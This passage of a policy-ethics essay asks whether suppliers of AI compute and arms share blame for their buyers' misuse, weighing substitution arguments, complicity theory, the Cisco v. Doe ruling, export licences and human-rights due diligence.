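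Chinese companies then gained ground quickly. According to figures from the market research firm IDC, reported in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from more than 300,000. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000, while Huawei's rose by at most 270,000, roughly half as much. Other Chinese companies may have made up much of the rest, since nine of the eleven that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

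Chip counts probably overstate how far Chinese chips have replaced Nvidia's, because a Huawei chip may do less work than an Nvidia chip. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported that Nvidia kept its lead in training the most capable models even after Chinese chips had taken more than half of the Chinese market.

A seller also can't tell from market shares whether another supplier would fill a particular order it refused. Suppose Huawei can make 800,000 chips, Chinese customers want 1.5 million, and Huawei sells everything it makes. If Nvidia then sold China 100,000 chips, China would have 100,000 more than it would have had without the sale. Refusing an order makes no difference only if another supplier has chips to spare. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* argued in 2025 that American sales would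 add to China's computing power in this way while Beijing kept building up its own industry.

Over several years, though, refusing to sell may help create the replacement supplier. Jensen Huang says Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press report. By the time Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips. If the controls made Huawei grow faster, China will eventually recover some of the compute it lost. The amount is uncertain because Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway.

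An exporter could therefore make a fair case that China would at least partly replace an ordinary accelerator the exporter refused to sell. The case is much weaker for the chips that Chinese labs most want for training frontier models, though it will get stronger if Huawei's chips improve.

### When another buyer takes the chips

A company that sells compute to a lawful domestic lab can make this argument in two ways. If it refuses to sell, the lab may find another supplier, and the chips the lab would have used may go to another lab. The second version is less useful to arms makers, because they build many large weapons to order and refusing an order can mean that they build fewer. When AI chips are scarce, another customer is waiting for every chip that one customer doesn't get.

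AI chips were very scarce for most of 2026. *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reported that Nvidia's customers planned purchases that would double its revenue the following year. The company expected growth of only about 70%, because its suppliers, above all the makers of memory chips, couldn't keep up. The difference came to more than $100 billion of equipment. Some businesses faced a wait of eight to twelve months.

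A hypothetical supplier has one million chips to sell to three labs that each want 400,000, so it allots each lab a third, about 333,000. If it then cuts off Lab A, the other two labs will each take only about 67,000 more. Together they take about 133,000 of Lab A's chips, and 200,000 go unsold. If the labs wanted more chips, more of Lab A's share would go to its competitors.

| Chips each lab wants | Lab A's chips that go to the other two | Chips left over |
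|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 133,000 | 200,000 |
| 450,000 | 233,000 | 100,000 |
| 500,000 | 333,000 | 0 |

In a real shortage, the leftover chips would soon go to other customers, such as banks or drug companies, whose work may be much less dangerous.

What a supplier achieves by refusing a lab depends on who gets the chips instead. As a simplification, suppose that three labs have equal numbers of chips, that the danger from each grows in proportion to its chips, and that Lab A's work is twice as dangerous per chip as the others'. If all of Lab A's chips go to the other two, the total danger falls by a quarter. If the three labs are equally dangerous per chip, the total doesn't fall, and it could rise if a larger share lets one of the remaining labs train a riskier model than any of the three could have trained before. A supplier in a shortage may well be right that refusing one lab won't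 reduce the total amount of frontier AI work, but it can't infer from this that it makes no difference which labs do the work.

Lab A will meanwhile look for chips elsewhere. If other suppliers have sold out, it must outbid their customers, and if it succeeds, the labs may have just swapped suppliers. Lab A could also switch to another make of chip, but that takes a lot of engineering. According to Just Security, Anthropic first trained its models on Nvidia's chips and has since moved most of its computing to other companies' hardware.

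Some suppliers are much easier to replace than others. A small cloud provider that rents out the same Nvidia chips as twenty competitors can plausibly say that a lab it refuses would go to one of them. Nvidia has a weaker claim. It is spending billions of dollars to reserve production capacity through 2028 at nearly every stage of its supply chain, according to *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026). The more of that capacity Nvidia holds, the harder it will be for a rival to make chips for the buyers Nvidia refuses.

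The shortage may not last. By late November 2026 sellers suddenly had a surplus of servers and rental rates were falling, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. In a glut, a lab that one supplier refuses can find another within days, and the first supplier's chips may stand idle instead of going to a competing lab. The price effect also returns, because a lab with a fixed budget can rent a quarter more compute if the price falls by a fifth. Each extra supplier that competes for the lab's business may therefore increase the compute it can rent.

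A supplier therefore has to know the market before it can say that its choice of customer makes no difference. Nvidia is better placed to know than most suppliers. According to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*, Huang has always watched closely how the company's chips are divided among its cloud customers. Nvidia could hardly claim ignorance like Christensen's official who never looked at the evidence.

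## The legitimate-customer defence and the idea of complicity

A supplier that can't show that its sales make no difference may still say that it sold to a lawful customer, and that the customer alone must answer for what happened next. Hammond relied on this too when he called the Hong Kong tear gas a "legitimate export". Spelled out, the legitimate-customer defence has four premises:

1. The buyer may lawfully own the goods.
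2. The goods have proper uses.
3. The seller knows of no specific plan to misuse them.
4. When people freely choose to misuse what they own, they alone are responsible.

Sellers tend to argue about the facts of the sale without stating their moral conclusion, which is that the misuse is the buyer's fault alone. Even if a seller proves that the buyer was lawful, the goods were useful and the plot was secret, that conclusion does not yet follow.

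Arms companies use the legitimate-customer defence when they sell to a recognised government, which needs an army and a police force. Gun dealers use it when a buyer has passed any check the law requires and probably wants to hunt or protect a home. Compute suppliers use it when they sell to a lawful AI company whose work is mostly harmless. Jensen Huang's remark that Nvidia does not run other companies is a short version of the same defence.

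The legitimate-customer defence works better when somebody else can deal with the misuse. If a gun owner shoots a neighbour, the police will look for him and a court can imprison him, so the dealer has some excuse for leaving the matter to them. Nobody will arrest a government whose own police are gassing protesters. A domestic AI lab has to obey the courts, as a gun owner does, but courts mostly act after the harm, and no court could remedy a catastrophe that killed a large part of the population. The lab's supplier therefore has less excuse than the gun dealer for leaving everything to the law.

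### What makes a supplier complicit

In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their 2013 book, Chiara Lepora of Médecins Sans Frontières and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity as contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. They distinguish accomplices from "co-principals", who carry out a wrong together and each bear full responsibility for it, and from people who contribute nothing, such as someone who pardons a crime long after it happened.

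On this account, a buyer can be fully to blame for a misuse while the seller is also to blame for helping. The buyer's blame need not reduce the seller's, so the claim that the buyer *alone* is responsible needs a separate argument.

*Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies the account to fertility clinics and lists its minimum conditions. The contribution must be voluntary and not accidental. The contributor must also know, or be culpable for not knowing, both that the act contributes to something and that what it contributes to is wrong. The contributor doesn't have to want the wrong to happen.

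How much blame they deserve depends on four factors, which Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, puts into an equation:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the accomplice's responsibility, which depends on how freely they acted and what they knew. B is the badness of the wrong. C is the size of the contribution, including how essential it was, how close it was to the wrong in the causal chain, and whether anyone could undo it. S is how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, but R is zero, so the teller deserves no blame. A supplier who cares only about the money can still deserve blame, because the first part of the equation doesn't contain S.

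B measures the deed, not the person who does it. georgia15's reading notes, *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)*, quote a case from the book in which Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress, so an accomplice isn't always the lesser offender.

All of this blame is *pro tanto*, meaning it counts against an act without settling whether the act was wrong overall. Lepora and Goodin had in mind aid workers, who may have to provide for a warlord to reach starving people. Lepora and Goodin would rather call this a lesser evil than say good intentions make the contribution innocent.

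The philosopher Christopher Kutz starts from cases in which one person's contribution made no difference. About 1,000 Allied aircraft, with 8,000 crew, firebombed Dresden in 1945, and just as many civilians would have died if one plane had not flown. Kutz argues that each airman is nevertheless accountable, because anyone who intentionally takes part in what others do is accountable for it. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, doubts that anyone should accuse an individual airman of homicide, but thinks that an airman who felt no regret would be morally defective.

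Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) treats suppliers that fill a customer's order separately, under "facilitation", which means aiding a wrong without intentionally promoting it. Such a supplier hasn't joined its customer's project in the way an airman joins a raid. Lawson (2013) would extend Kutz's principle to everyone who knowingly participates in a collective harm. With that extension, Kutz's approach covers many of the same suppliers as Lepora and Goodin's, but theirs better explains why some deserve more blame than others.

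On either view, having competitors doesn't make a supplier innocent. *An ethical defense of safer supply*, drawing on the philosopher Gregory Mellema, gives the example of Red, who sells Pat a gun to murder Zed with. Red is complicit even if Pat could have bought a gun from somebody else. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, the availability of other sellers lowers Red's score for contribution, but not to zero.

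The more a company shapes its product around a wrongful use, the less it can say that the use is solely the customer's responsibility. In Reagle's view, consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals in the tracking. A researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm that the regime later adopts is at most a contributor.

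### Scoring a tear gas sale and a compute sale

Suppose the British firm with the open licence of July 2015 ships tear gas to the Hong Kong police a few months later, after the public has seen how the police used the last batch. Suppose also that a cloud provider rents machines to a domestic frontier lab for a large training run that will in fact expose the public to an unjustifiable risk. The provider has read the public warnings about such work but knows little about the lab's precautions. The scores below, from 0 to 1, are invented for illustration.

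| Factor | Tear gas | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Badness of the wrong (B) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Responsibility (R) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Contribution (C) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Shared purpose (S) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Blame | 0.05 | 0.19 |

Gassing peaceful protesters is a serious wrong, though it rarely kills them. The firm chooses to sell the gas and knows how the police behave, so its responsibility is close to the maximum. Its contribution is small if Hammond was right that the police could buy the gas elsewhere. The firm wants only the money, so it doesn't share the police's purpose.

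In the compute sale, the lab does wrong by risking other people's lives, even if no harm results. The provider contributes a great deal, because the lab can't train the model without machines and the provider could switch off the ones it supplies at any time. The provider doesn't want to endanger anyone, but if it owns a stake in the lab, it may be eager for this training run to go ahead, whereas the tear gas firm has no interest in breaking up a protest.

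The provider comes out more than three times as blameworthy as the tear gas firm, despite its lower responsibility score, because the wrong is worse and its contribution is larger. If its responsibility score fell from 0.3 to below about 0.08, on the grounds that an honest provider could hardly have known the run was unjustifiable, the tear gas firm would be more blameworthy. If the risk is justifiable, the provider contributes to no wrong. The equation is also crude in that it doesn't multiply shared purpose by the badness of the wrong, so eagerly sharing a shoplifter's aims adds as much blame as eagerly sharing a murderer's. It is useful for locating the disagreement, which is mainly about contribution for the tear gas and mainly about knowledge for the compute.

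### Lawful buyers and mixed needs

A customer's legal status is some evidence that it can be trusted, especially where the law is well designed, but that evidence is limited. Apartheid South Africa was a recognised state when British companies armed it. Recognition shows who governs a country, but little about how they treat the people in it. Similarly, a background check shows only that a gun buyer has no disqualifying record so far. An AI lab may be lawful partly because legislators haven't yet decided what to forbid. A seller can reasonably start by trusting a lawful customer, but can't reasonably keep trusting it regardless of what it learns.

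The claim that the goods have proper uses is nearly always true, which makes it a weak defence. *Arming the Outlaws* (Christensen, 2019) considers the hardest case, where the buyer oppresses people but also has a real need for weapons. An outlaw state may face attack by another aggressor. Its rulers will mostly want to keep their own power, but they may also protect their citizens by fighting back. In The Conversation, Christensen gives the example of Lend-Lease, the American programme that sent arms to the Soviet Union during the Second World War. Stalin's government was appalling, but the weapons helped the Red Army fight off the Nazis, who would have been worse.

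Christensen thinks such cases are rare. The regime can turn the weapons on its own people, and it may pass them on or lose them to looters. Looting is most likely in a crisis, which is also when the case for sending weapons tends to be strongest. He therefore requires the seller to reasonably expect that the weapons will protect people overall, taking into account what the regime will do with them afterwards, even if the buyer might have a proper use in mind. Lepora and Goodin could add that even a justified shipment to Stalin contributed to some of his crimes, and that the Americans had reason to limit the damage.

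An arms maker can sometimes meet only an oppressive state's legitimate needs, by selling it air-defence missiles but no riot gear. This is harder for an exporter of AI chips, because the same chip can be used to analyse hospital scans or to search for dissidents. The exporter may be able to sell to a hospital and refuse the security ministry, if it has good reason to think the hospital will keep the chips. When one Chinese cloud company serves both, the exporter has to judge what the company will do with the whole shipment.

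A domestic lab also has mixed needs. It may use one cluster to look for new medicines and, later the same day, to prepare a dangerous training run. Unlike a missile maker, its cloud provider can in principle rent out the machines for one job and refuse them for another, but only if it has some idea which job the lab is running.

### What the seller could have found out

A seller can keep the third premise true by deliberately not asking. Stanbury and colleagues call this wilful ignorance and give the example of a fertility doctor who encourages patients to pay for extra treatments without knowing that they don't work, though any fertility doctor should know. The case is different if a manufacturer has hidden the evidence and the doctor could not have found it. In passages that georgia15 quotes, Lepora and Goodin hold people responsible for what they "could and should have known", which covers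 only facts that they were able to discover and that deserved the time and effort.

By this test, a chip designer that never deals with the lab has a better excuse than a cloud provider. But what a company can discover depends partly on its own arrangements. A cloud provider might promise never to look at what its customers run, and later say truthfully that it couldn't have known. Many customers want that promise for honest commercial reasons. It would be fairer to apply the test to the time when the provider signed the contract, when it could have asked about the lab's plans or kept a right to ask later.

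A company with many customers can know that some of them will misuse its product without knowing of any specific plan. Suppose a dealer sells guns to 1,000 people, each with a one in 1,000 chance of committing murder with the gun. Any one sale is very unlikely to lead to a murder, but the chance that at least one of them will is 63%. With 10,000 customers, it is practically certain, so the dealer knows that the business will arm murderers. Mexico raised a version of this problem in its American lawsuit against the gun maker Smith & Wesson.

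Calling the dealer an accomplice to each murder seems too harsh, since car dealers can make the same calculation about road deaths. But the dealer knows enough to have a duty to sell with some care. If a cheap check would halve the number of murders and the dealer skips it, the dealer can't plead ignorance merely because no one knows yet which customers will kill.

Cloud providers with thousands of small customers are in much the same position on fraud. Suppliers of frontier labs are not, because there are too few labs. A supplier knows each lab by name but doesn't know how a particular one will behave.

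Even a careful seller's customer may change. An exporter that armed a decent government isn't to blame if officers overthrow it ten years later, unless the coup was foreseeable at the time of the sale. If the exporter keeps sending ammunition to the officers, it contributes again, now knowing more. Renting out compute is more like sending the ammunition, because the provider supplies an AI lab every hour and can seldom say that everything it supplied came before the lab changed.

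### Knowing about a wrong and meaning to help it

A taxi driver overhears a passenger on the phone planning to beat up a man at their destination, and drives on to earn the fare. The driver knows about the planned beating but doesn't intend it. The driver would still earn the fare if the man turned out to be away and the passenger's plan failed.

Companies that sell to wrongdoers are nearly always like the driver, so a rule that punishes only those who mean to help will clear almost all of them. A rule that requires only knowledge will catch the ones who understood what they were doing. Lepora and Goodin count knowledge as enough for complicity and treat a shared purpose as making it worse. That seems morally right, because the victim of the beating has a complaint against the driver even if the driver was indifferent.

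American courts have disagreed about the state of mind required for complicity under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which gives federal courts jurisdiction over foreigners' claims for certain violations of international law. According to the *Amici Brief* (2025) in a case against the network equipment company Cisco, the federal appeals courts for the Second and Fourth Circuits required a purpose of helping the wrongdoer, while the Ninth Circuit, like the Eleventh before it, accepted knowing assistance.

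Courts have disagreed about whether a supplier must intend to help a crime or only know that it is helping, partly because international law contains both standards. The treaty that set up the International Criminal Court covers help given "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime. Earlier war crimes courts had convicted people for helping knowingly. In 1946 a British military court sentenced to death the owner of a firm that had supplied Zyklon B, a pesticide with ordinary uses, because he knew that the SS was killing people with it. In 2011, by contrast, the Fourth Circuit rejected a suit by Kurdish victims of Iraqi mustard gas against Alcolac, an American company that had sold Iraq an ingredient, because they had not adequately alleged that the company meant to help Iraq gas anyone.

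The purpose rule also has practical appeal for judges because it lets companies trade with unpleasant governments without fearing a lawsuit over everything those governments do. But a court could give honest traders much of that protection by requiring proof that a company actually knew of a particular wrong and contributed substantially to it.

### How Cisco v. Doe ended

The case against Cisco is the closest thing to a test of the legitimate-customer defence for computing equipment sold to a rival state. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government banned in 1999, sued the company in 2011. They alleged that Cisco had designed much of the Golden Shield, a surveillance system that helped officials to find, arrest and torture them. In *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023), the Ninth Circuit let the claims go ahead, holding that knowing assistance with a substantial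 effect on the abuses was enough for liability and that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged it. In its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025), Cisco asked the Supreme Court to decide, among other things, whether "mere knowledge" was enough.

The Court ruled for Cisco on 23 June 2026 without answering that question. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for six of the nine justices in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) that courts may not create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute. Only Congress can do that, partly because such suits affect foreign policy. If nobody can sue for the torture itself under the statute, nobody can sue a company for assisting it. The majority didn't rule out suits over three offences that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century, including piracy and attacks on the rights of ambassadors. One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives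 under a 1991 law against anyone who "subjects" a person to torture. Eight justices agreed that this law doesn't cover people who only help.

Cisco may still have behaved improperly, but the case never went to trial, and the courts took the allegations as true only to decide whether the case could proceed. According to the complaint, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor summarised it in dissent, Cisco promised to tailor the system to the campaign against Falun Gong and described believers as "viruses" in internal files. Engineers in California allegedly kept supporting and expanding the system after the first sale. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*, reports that the Associated Press had seen a 2008 Cisco presentation claiming that its products could identify over 90% of Falun Gong material on the web.

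If the allegations are true, the legitimate-customer defence fails in any form. The customer was a recognised government and network equipment has many proper uses, but Cisco would have known of the specific misuse and built the product to suit it. That would put Cisco close to Reagle's consultants with their biometric database. A company that sold standard accelerators to China through a distributor, without knowing who would use them, would have a far better defence. That defence would be much weaker if the company's engineers helped a police ministry adapt the accelerators for tracking dissidents.

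David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026) that the decision makes it harder to hold American companies liable for complicity in abuses overseas. He had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs. His title overstates the ruling's effect, since export controls still apply and Congress could create a right to sue. Such suits were also rare. A study that Sotomayor cites counted 300 in the statute's history up to 2022, of which 52 succeeded. Still, foreign victims have lost one of the few ways to hold an American supplier liable for its part in torture.

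Only foreigners can sue under the statute, so if a domestic lab caused a disaster in the United States, American victims would need another basis for suing its cloud provider. Under the test for aiding and abetting that Sotomayor quotes from a 2023 case about whether Twitter had helped terrorists, the defendant must have culpably taken part in a wrongful act so as to help "make it succeed". A lab that causes a catastrophe by accident had no plan to cause one, so its supplier can't have helped such a plan succeed. The victims would have to show that the training run was itself a wrongful act, and that the provider knew enough about its dangers to be culpable for helping the lab carry it out.

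## Whether a government licence relieves the seller of responsibility

An arms exporter accused of complicity can usually also argue in its defence that a government examined and approved the sale. In 2016 activist shareholders challenged Sir Roger Carr, then chairman of BAE Systems, about selling arms to Saudi Arabia, which was bombing Yemen. Amnesty International's *Outsourcing Responsibility* (2019) quotes his reply, "We are not here to judge the way that other governments work." He said the company would stop when the British government told it to.

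The legitimate-customer defence depends on the buyer's standing. Carr relied instead on the licensing government's judgement, which is harder to dismiss because officials examine these sales and sometimes refuse them.

### Why companies say governments should decide

A government can ask its diplomats, spies and allies what a buyer is likely to do with a weapon. Much of what they know is secret, and a company may have no lawful way to see it. If officials who have seen this intelligence think a sale is safe, a company relying on public information has little reason to reject their judgment.

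Companies also argue that foreign policy belongs to elected bodies. A Rolls-Royce spokesperson, asked about exports to the Philippines, said that choosing acceptable markets was the job of governments and "not of individual companies". Suppose a parliament votes to arm a country under invasion, and only one company makes the air-defence missiles it needs. If the company refuses because a few large shareholders dislike the war, those shareholders have overruled the parliament, and people may die as a result. Voters can't remove the company's board as they could a government.

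Buyers have an interest in this too. Few countries would depend on a foreign fighter jet if its maker might cut them off whenever it disapproved of their conduct. Thales, the French arms company, told Amnesty that any attempt to control its products after delivery would look like "an unacceptable breach of sovereignty".

These are good reasons for a company to take its government's view seriously. But a licence usually permits a sale without requiring it. A company that turns down an order officials would have allowed breaks no law, and the government can still send other weapons or find another supplier. The democratic argument is much stronger when the government has itself promised the weapons, or when no other company can make them.

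A licence is also evidence that the sale is acceptable, since well-informed people reviewed it and did not object. The strength of that evidence depends on what they reviewed and why they approved the sale.

### What Amnesty asked the companies

Between September and December 2018 Amnesty reviewed the published policies of 22 arms companies, including the nine largest. It also sent each of them 12 questions, including whether the company assessed the misuse of its products independently of government licensing and whether it had ever withdrawn from supplying a customer because of its own findings about human rights.

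Fourteen companies, including Boeing, did not reply. The eight that did were Airbus, BAE Systems, Leonardo, Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, Rolls-Royce, Saab and Thales, all of which supplied the Saudi-led coalition fighting in Yemen. None of the eight tried to answer the 12 questions.

Airbus said it did business ethically and monitored changes in international law so that its sales complied with sanctions. Raytheon referred Amnesty to an earlier exchange about a bomb that had hit homes in Sana'a in August 2017, killing 16 civilians. Amnesty had traced a fragment of the bomb to a Raytheon factory in Arizona and asked what the company had done in response. Raytheon had replied that it did not give out information about products or customers, and that the State Department, the Defense Department and Congress reviewed such exports in advance.

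BAE Systems gave more evidence of checks. Its trading policy requires staff to ask whether a buyer can reasonably be expected to use a product to violate human rights, and to send risky sales to senior managers, in some cases the chief executive. But about Saudi Arabia, it said only that its activities were "subject to UK government approval and oversight". When Amnesty concluded that the companies were failing to carry out adequate checks, BAE Systems called the claim false and said that governments had kept the final decision on arms exports for themselves.

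Amnesty acknowledges that it could not measure how well the companies' procedures worked in practice. A company that had turned down a customer might also keep this secret to avoid giving offence. The study is therefore better evidence of how companies defend themselves than of everything they do. Still, Amnesty asked each company for one example of withdrawing on its own initiative, and none gave one.

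Company policies have changed since then, at least on paper. The legal scholar Alwishewa reviewed ten large arms companies in *Human Rights Due Diligence for Arms Companies* (2024) and found that all had published a statement on human rights. Northrop Grumman, which had not replied to Amnesty, now has a policy that allows it to decline a lawful sale if the risk to human rights or to its reputation is unacceptable. RTX, formerly Raytheon, has a council that helps assess risky sales. But few of the companies explained how they judged a buyer, and Alwishewa reports in *At the Crossroads of Business, Human Rights and Security* (2025) that progress has stalled since 2022.

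### The United Nations standard

Carr's position is incompatible with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not legally binding but which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. Under the principles, states must protect people from abuses by companies, and companies must respect human rights whatever their own governments do. This responsibility covers harm that a company causes or contributes to. A company should also try to prevent or reduce harm directly linked to its products through a business relationship, even if it did not contribute to that harm.

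If a company sells bombs to an air force that then uses them to hit a school, the company is at least linked to the harm. Amnesty argues that Raytheon could be said to have contributed to such harm, because it kept a close relationship with the Saudi forces while the violations continued.

In 2022 the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights applied the principles to weapons in *Responsible business conduct in the arms sector*, which calls on companies to carry out their own checks "regardless of export licence decisions by States". According to the note, governments approve sales despite obvious risks because they rely on the same companies to equip their own forces, lawmakers want the jobs, and supplying arms helps keep allies. Senior defence officials often go on to work for the industry. Many governments keep their reasoning secret, and some courts refuse to review it.

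If the UN Working Group is right, a licence is weaker evidence than the companies suggest, because a government can have strong motives to approve a dangerous sale. But this doesn't answer the democratic argument. An elected government may openly decide that an alliance is worth the risk, and a company that disagrees needs a better objection than that officials had political motives, since politicians are supposed to have them. A better one is that no government, elected or not, has the authority to accept that risk on behalf of people in another country, who had no vote.

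Companies also say they can't find out enough to judge for themselves. Baydas (2025) replies in *Human Rights Due Diligence Within the Arms Industry* that long training and maintenance contracts keep companies in regular contact with their customers. BAE Systems had 6,100 employees in its Saudi subsidiary when Amnesty wrote to it, so it could hardly claim to have little contact with its customer, though a technician who services a jet won't necessarily know what the pilot hit.

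Sellers can also sometimes control how their products are used after a sale. Amnesty points out that more than 50 healthcare companies have acted to prevent their drugs from being used in American executions, for example by supplying only wholesalers who promise not to resell to prisons. Prisons largely lost their supply, though some states turned to other methods or concealed where they got their drugs. The example also shows that the industry's worry about company vetoes is reasonable. Elected legislatures had chosen the death penalty, and private companies made it harder to carry out. Companies could use the same power against policies that opponents of the death penalty support.

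European lawmakers have largely sided with the industry. As Baydas notes, the European Union's 2024 directive on corporate due diligence leaves out the arms sector on the grounds that export controls already cover it.

### What due diligence would require of an arms company

Human rights due diligence is a company's own process for finding, preventing and accounting for harm to people that is linked to its business. Suppose a government fighting rebels wants to buy guided bombs. Before assessing the buyer, the manufacturer has to decide who has the authority to refuse an order. Amnesty wants the board and the chief executive to share responsibility, since a compliance officer acting alone may find it hard to stop a billion-dollar sale.

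The company then assesses the weapon, the buyer and the destination together. Alwishewa argues that the more severe and likely the harm, the more thorough the inquiry should be. Bombs for an air force that has hit hospitals need far more scrutiny than radar for a coastguard. Alwishewa would exclude any buyer with a documented history of human rights abuses, which seems too strict. That rule would have prevented Lend-Lease to the Soviet Union, and it would exclude an army even after it had reformed. A strong presumption against such buyers would be more reasonable, and a buyer might overcome it by, for example, prosecuting the pilots who hit hospitals.

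If the company decides to go ahead, it should negotiate safeguards before signing, while the buyer still needs its agreement. Baydas recommends clauses that require the customer to be open and to cooperate with inquiries. The company could also reserve the right to suspend deliveries after a serious violation. Without that right, it may have to pay damages for breach of contract if it stops supplying.

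The company has to keep checking how its bombs are used after delivery. It can read UN and press reports of air strikes, ask the buyer to explain any that hit civilians, and mark the bombs so that investigators can trace fragments. An air force is unlikely to hand over its target lists, so the company may never know for certain what happened. But it can treat a refusal to answer as a reason to hold back the next shipment. If pressure fails, it should end the relationship.

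The company should also report publicly on the risks it found, let outside auditors check its work, and help compensate victims if it contributed to their injuries. Public reporting will be the hardest of these for an arms company, because its customers often insist on secrecy.

Little of this is specific to weapons. IPIS's *Human rights due diligence in the global defence industry* (2025) recommends that arms companies learn from the technology sector, where firms such as Ericsson already look for risks in how customers use their products.

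### Criminal complaints over licensed exports

Baydas writes that a valid licence does not protect a company from civil or criminal liability. That may be legally correct, but campaigners have had little success proving it in court.

On 8 October 2016 a coalition air strike killed six civilians in the Yemeni village of Deir Al-Hajari. Investigators found part of a bomb made by RWM Italia, a subsidiary of the German arms company Rheinmetall. In 2018 human rights groups filed a criminal complaint in Italy against the company's managers and the officials who had licensed its exports. The prosecutor investigated only the officials, and only for abuse of office, so no court ruled on whether the licence protected the managers. A judge closed the case in March 2023, finding that the officials had violated the Arms Trade Treaty but not that they had intended to enrich the company or harm the victims.

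The complainants then took Italy to the European Court of Human Rights. That application was still pending in May 2026, according to *ICC rejects request to open examination into complicity of Rheinmetall* (2026) by the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), a legal organisation that helped to bring the case. A French complaint that ECCHR and two other groups filed in June 2022 against Dassault Aviation, Thales and MBDA France was also pending.

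In 2019, ECCHR and five other organisations had also asked the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court to investigate company executives and government officials from five European countries. Their 350-page submission described 26 air strikes. "Hiding behind flawed government decision-making is not good enough," Amnesty International UK said of the companies. In May 2026, ECCHR reported that the prosecutor would not open an investigation and had given no specific legal reasoning.

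No court in these cases has tested a licence as a defence at trial, so these outcomes don't show that it is a good one. But for now a manager with a licence runs little risk of conviction, so the moral question matters more.

### A sound licence, a flawed one and a licence with a price

Suppose a democracy with a hostile neighbour orders air-defence missiles. The manufacturer tells its government everything it knows about the buyer. Officials check this against their intelligence, look at how the buyer stores its weapons, and approve the sale. Years later, a rogue officer uses one of the missiles to shoot down an airliner. If neither the officials nor the manufacturer could have foreseen this, the manufacturer isn't to blame. It was entitled to rely on the officials for facts they were better placed to know.

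Even a sound licence doesn't relieve a company of responsibility for acting on what it learns itself. If its engineers hear a month before delivery that the buyer plans to fire on civilian aircraft, the company can't use the previous year's government approval as a reason to ignore the warning. It should tell the government and hold the shipment in the meantime.

The Italian licences were much less sound. Since 2015, officials had had access to warnings that the coalition might use the weapons unlawfully. In 2016 the licensing authority pointed out to the foreign ministry that approving one Saudi order would let RWM Italia double its turnover. A company can't always tell when officials have ignored evidence, but the reports about Yemen were public, and RWM Italia knew who was buying its bombs. It had good reason to doubt that a careful official would have approved the sale, so it should have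 taken very little reassurance from the licence.

A company has even less excuse if it looks for a lenient government, because it can't claim to have deferred to official judgement when it chose the government that would approve the sale. According to Alwishewa, Rheinmetall used its Italian subsidiary to get around a German ban on arms exports to the Yemen conflict.

American chip sales to China raise a different problem, because the government that grants the licence also takes a share of the revenue. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In August President Trump announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for licences. Trump said he had first asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had negotiated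 it down to 15%.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China in return for a 25% share of the proceeds. The terms set in January 2026 turned that share into a tariff. The Commerce Department would consider licences case by case, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China, so the government could charge the 25% when they entered the United States. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government chose to tax an import.

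The US government would collect $2.5 billion from its 25% charge on $10 billion worth of re-exported H200s, and would lose that money if it refused the licences. Ordinary taxes also give governments an interest in their companies' sales, and France and Italy own large stakes in Thales and Leonardo, but this charge depends on the licensing decision itself. When chips are scarce, Nvidia could sell the same H200s to an American customer, and the government would collect its usual taxes but not the charge.

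Defenders of the arrangement could reply that $2.5 billion is tiny compared with the federal budget, that a tariff, if anything, discourages exports, and that the government had other reasons to change its mind, such as keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips. All of this may be true, but the payment does nothing to stop a Chinese military laboratory from using the chips, so it does not make a sale any less dangerous.

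Nvidia can therefore rely on such a licence only to the extent that officials judged the security risk separately from the money. Huang took part in the bargaining, so the company is better placed than most exporters to know how the licence was approved. Nvidia may still be able to justify a particular sale, such as one to a hospital that will keep the chips. But complying with export controls wouldn't be enough, and it would need its own evidence about the buyer.

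### No licence for a lab at home

A sale to a domestic lab needs no export licence, so the supplier can rely only on its own judgement and the lab's.

A supplier might answer that the legislature could have required a licence and chose not to. That choice may deserve respect, particularly if lawmakers debated the matter and decided that licensing would do more harm than good. But they may not have addressed it yet. Even a deliberate decision to leave such sales unlicensed is a judgement about what the law should require in general, and a cloud provider can't infer from it whether a particular lab is careful. The provider also remains free to refuse the lab.

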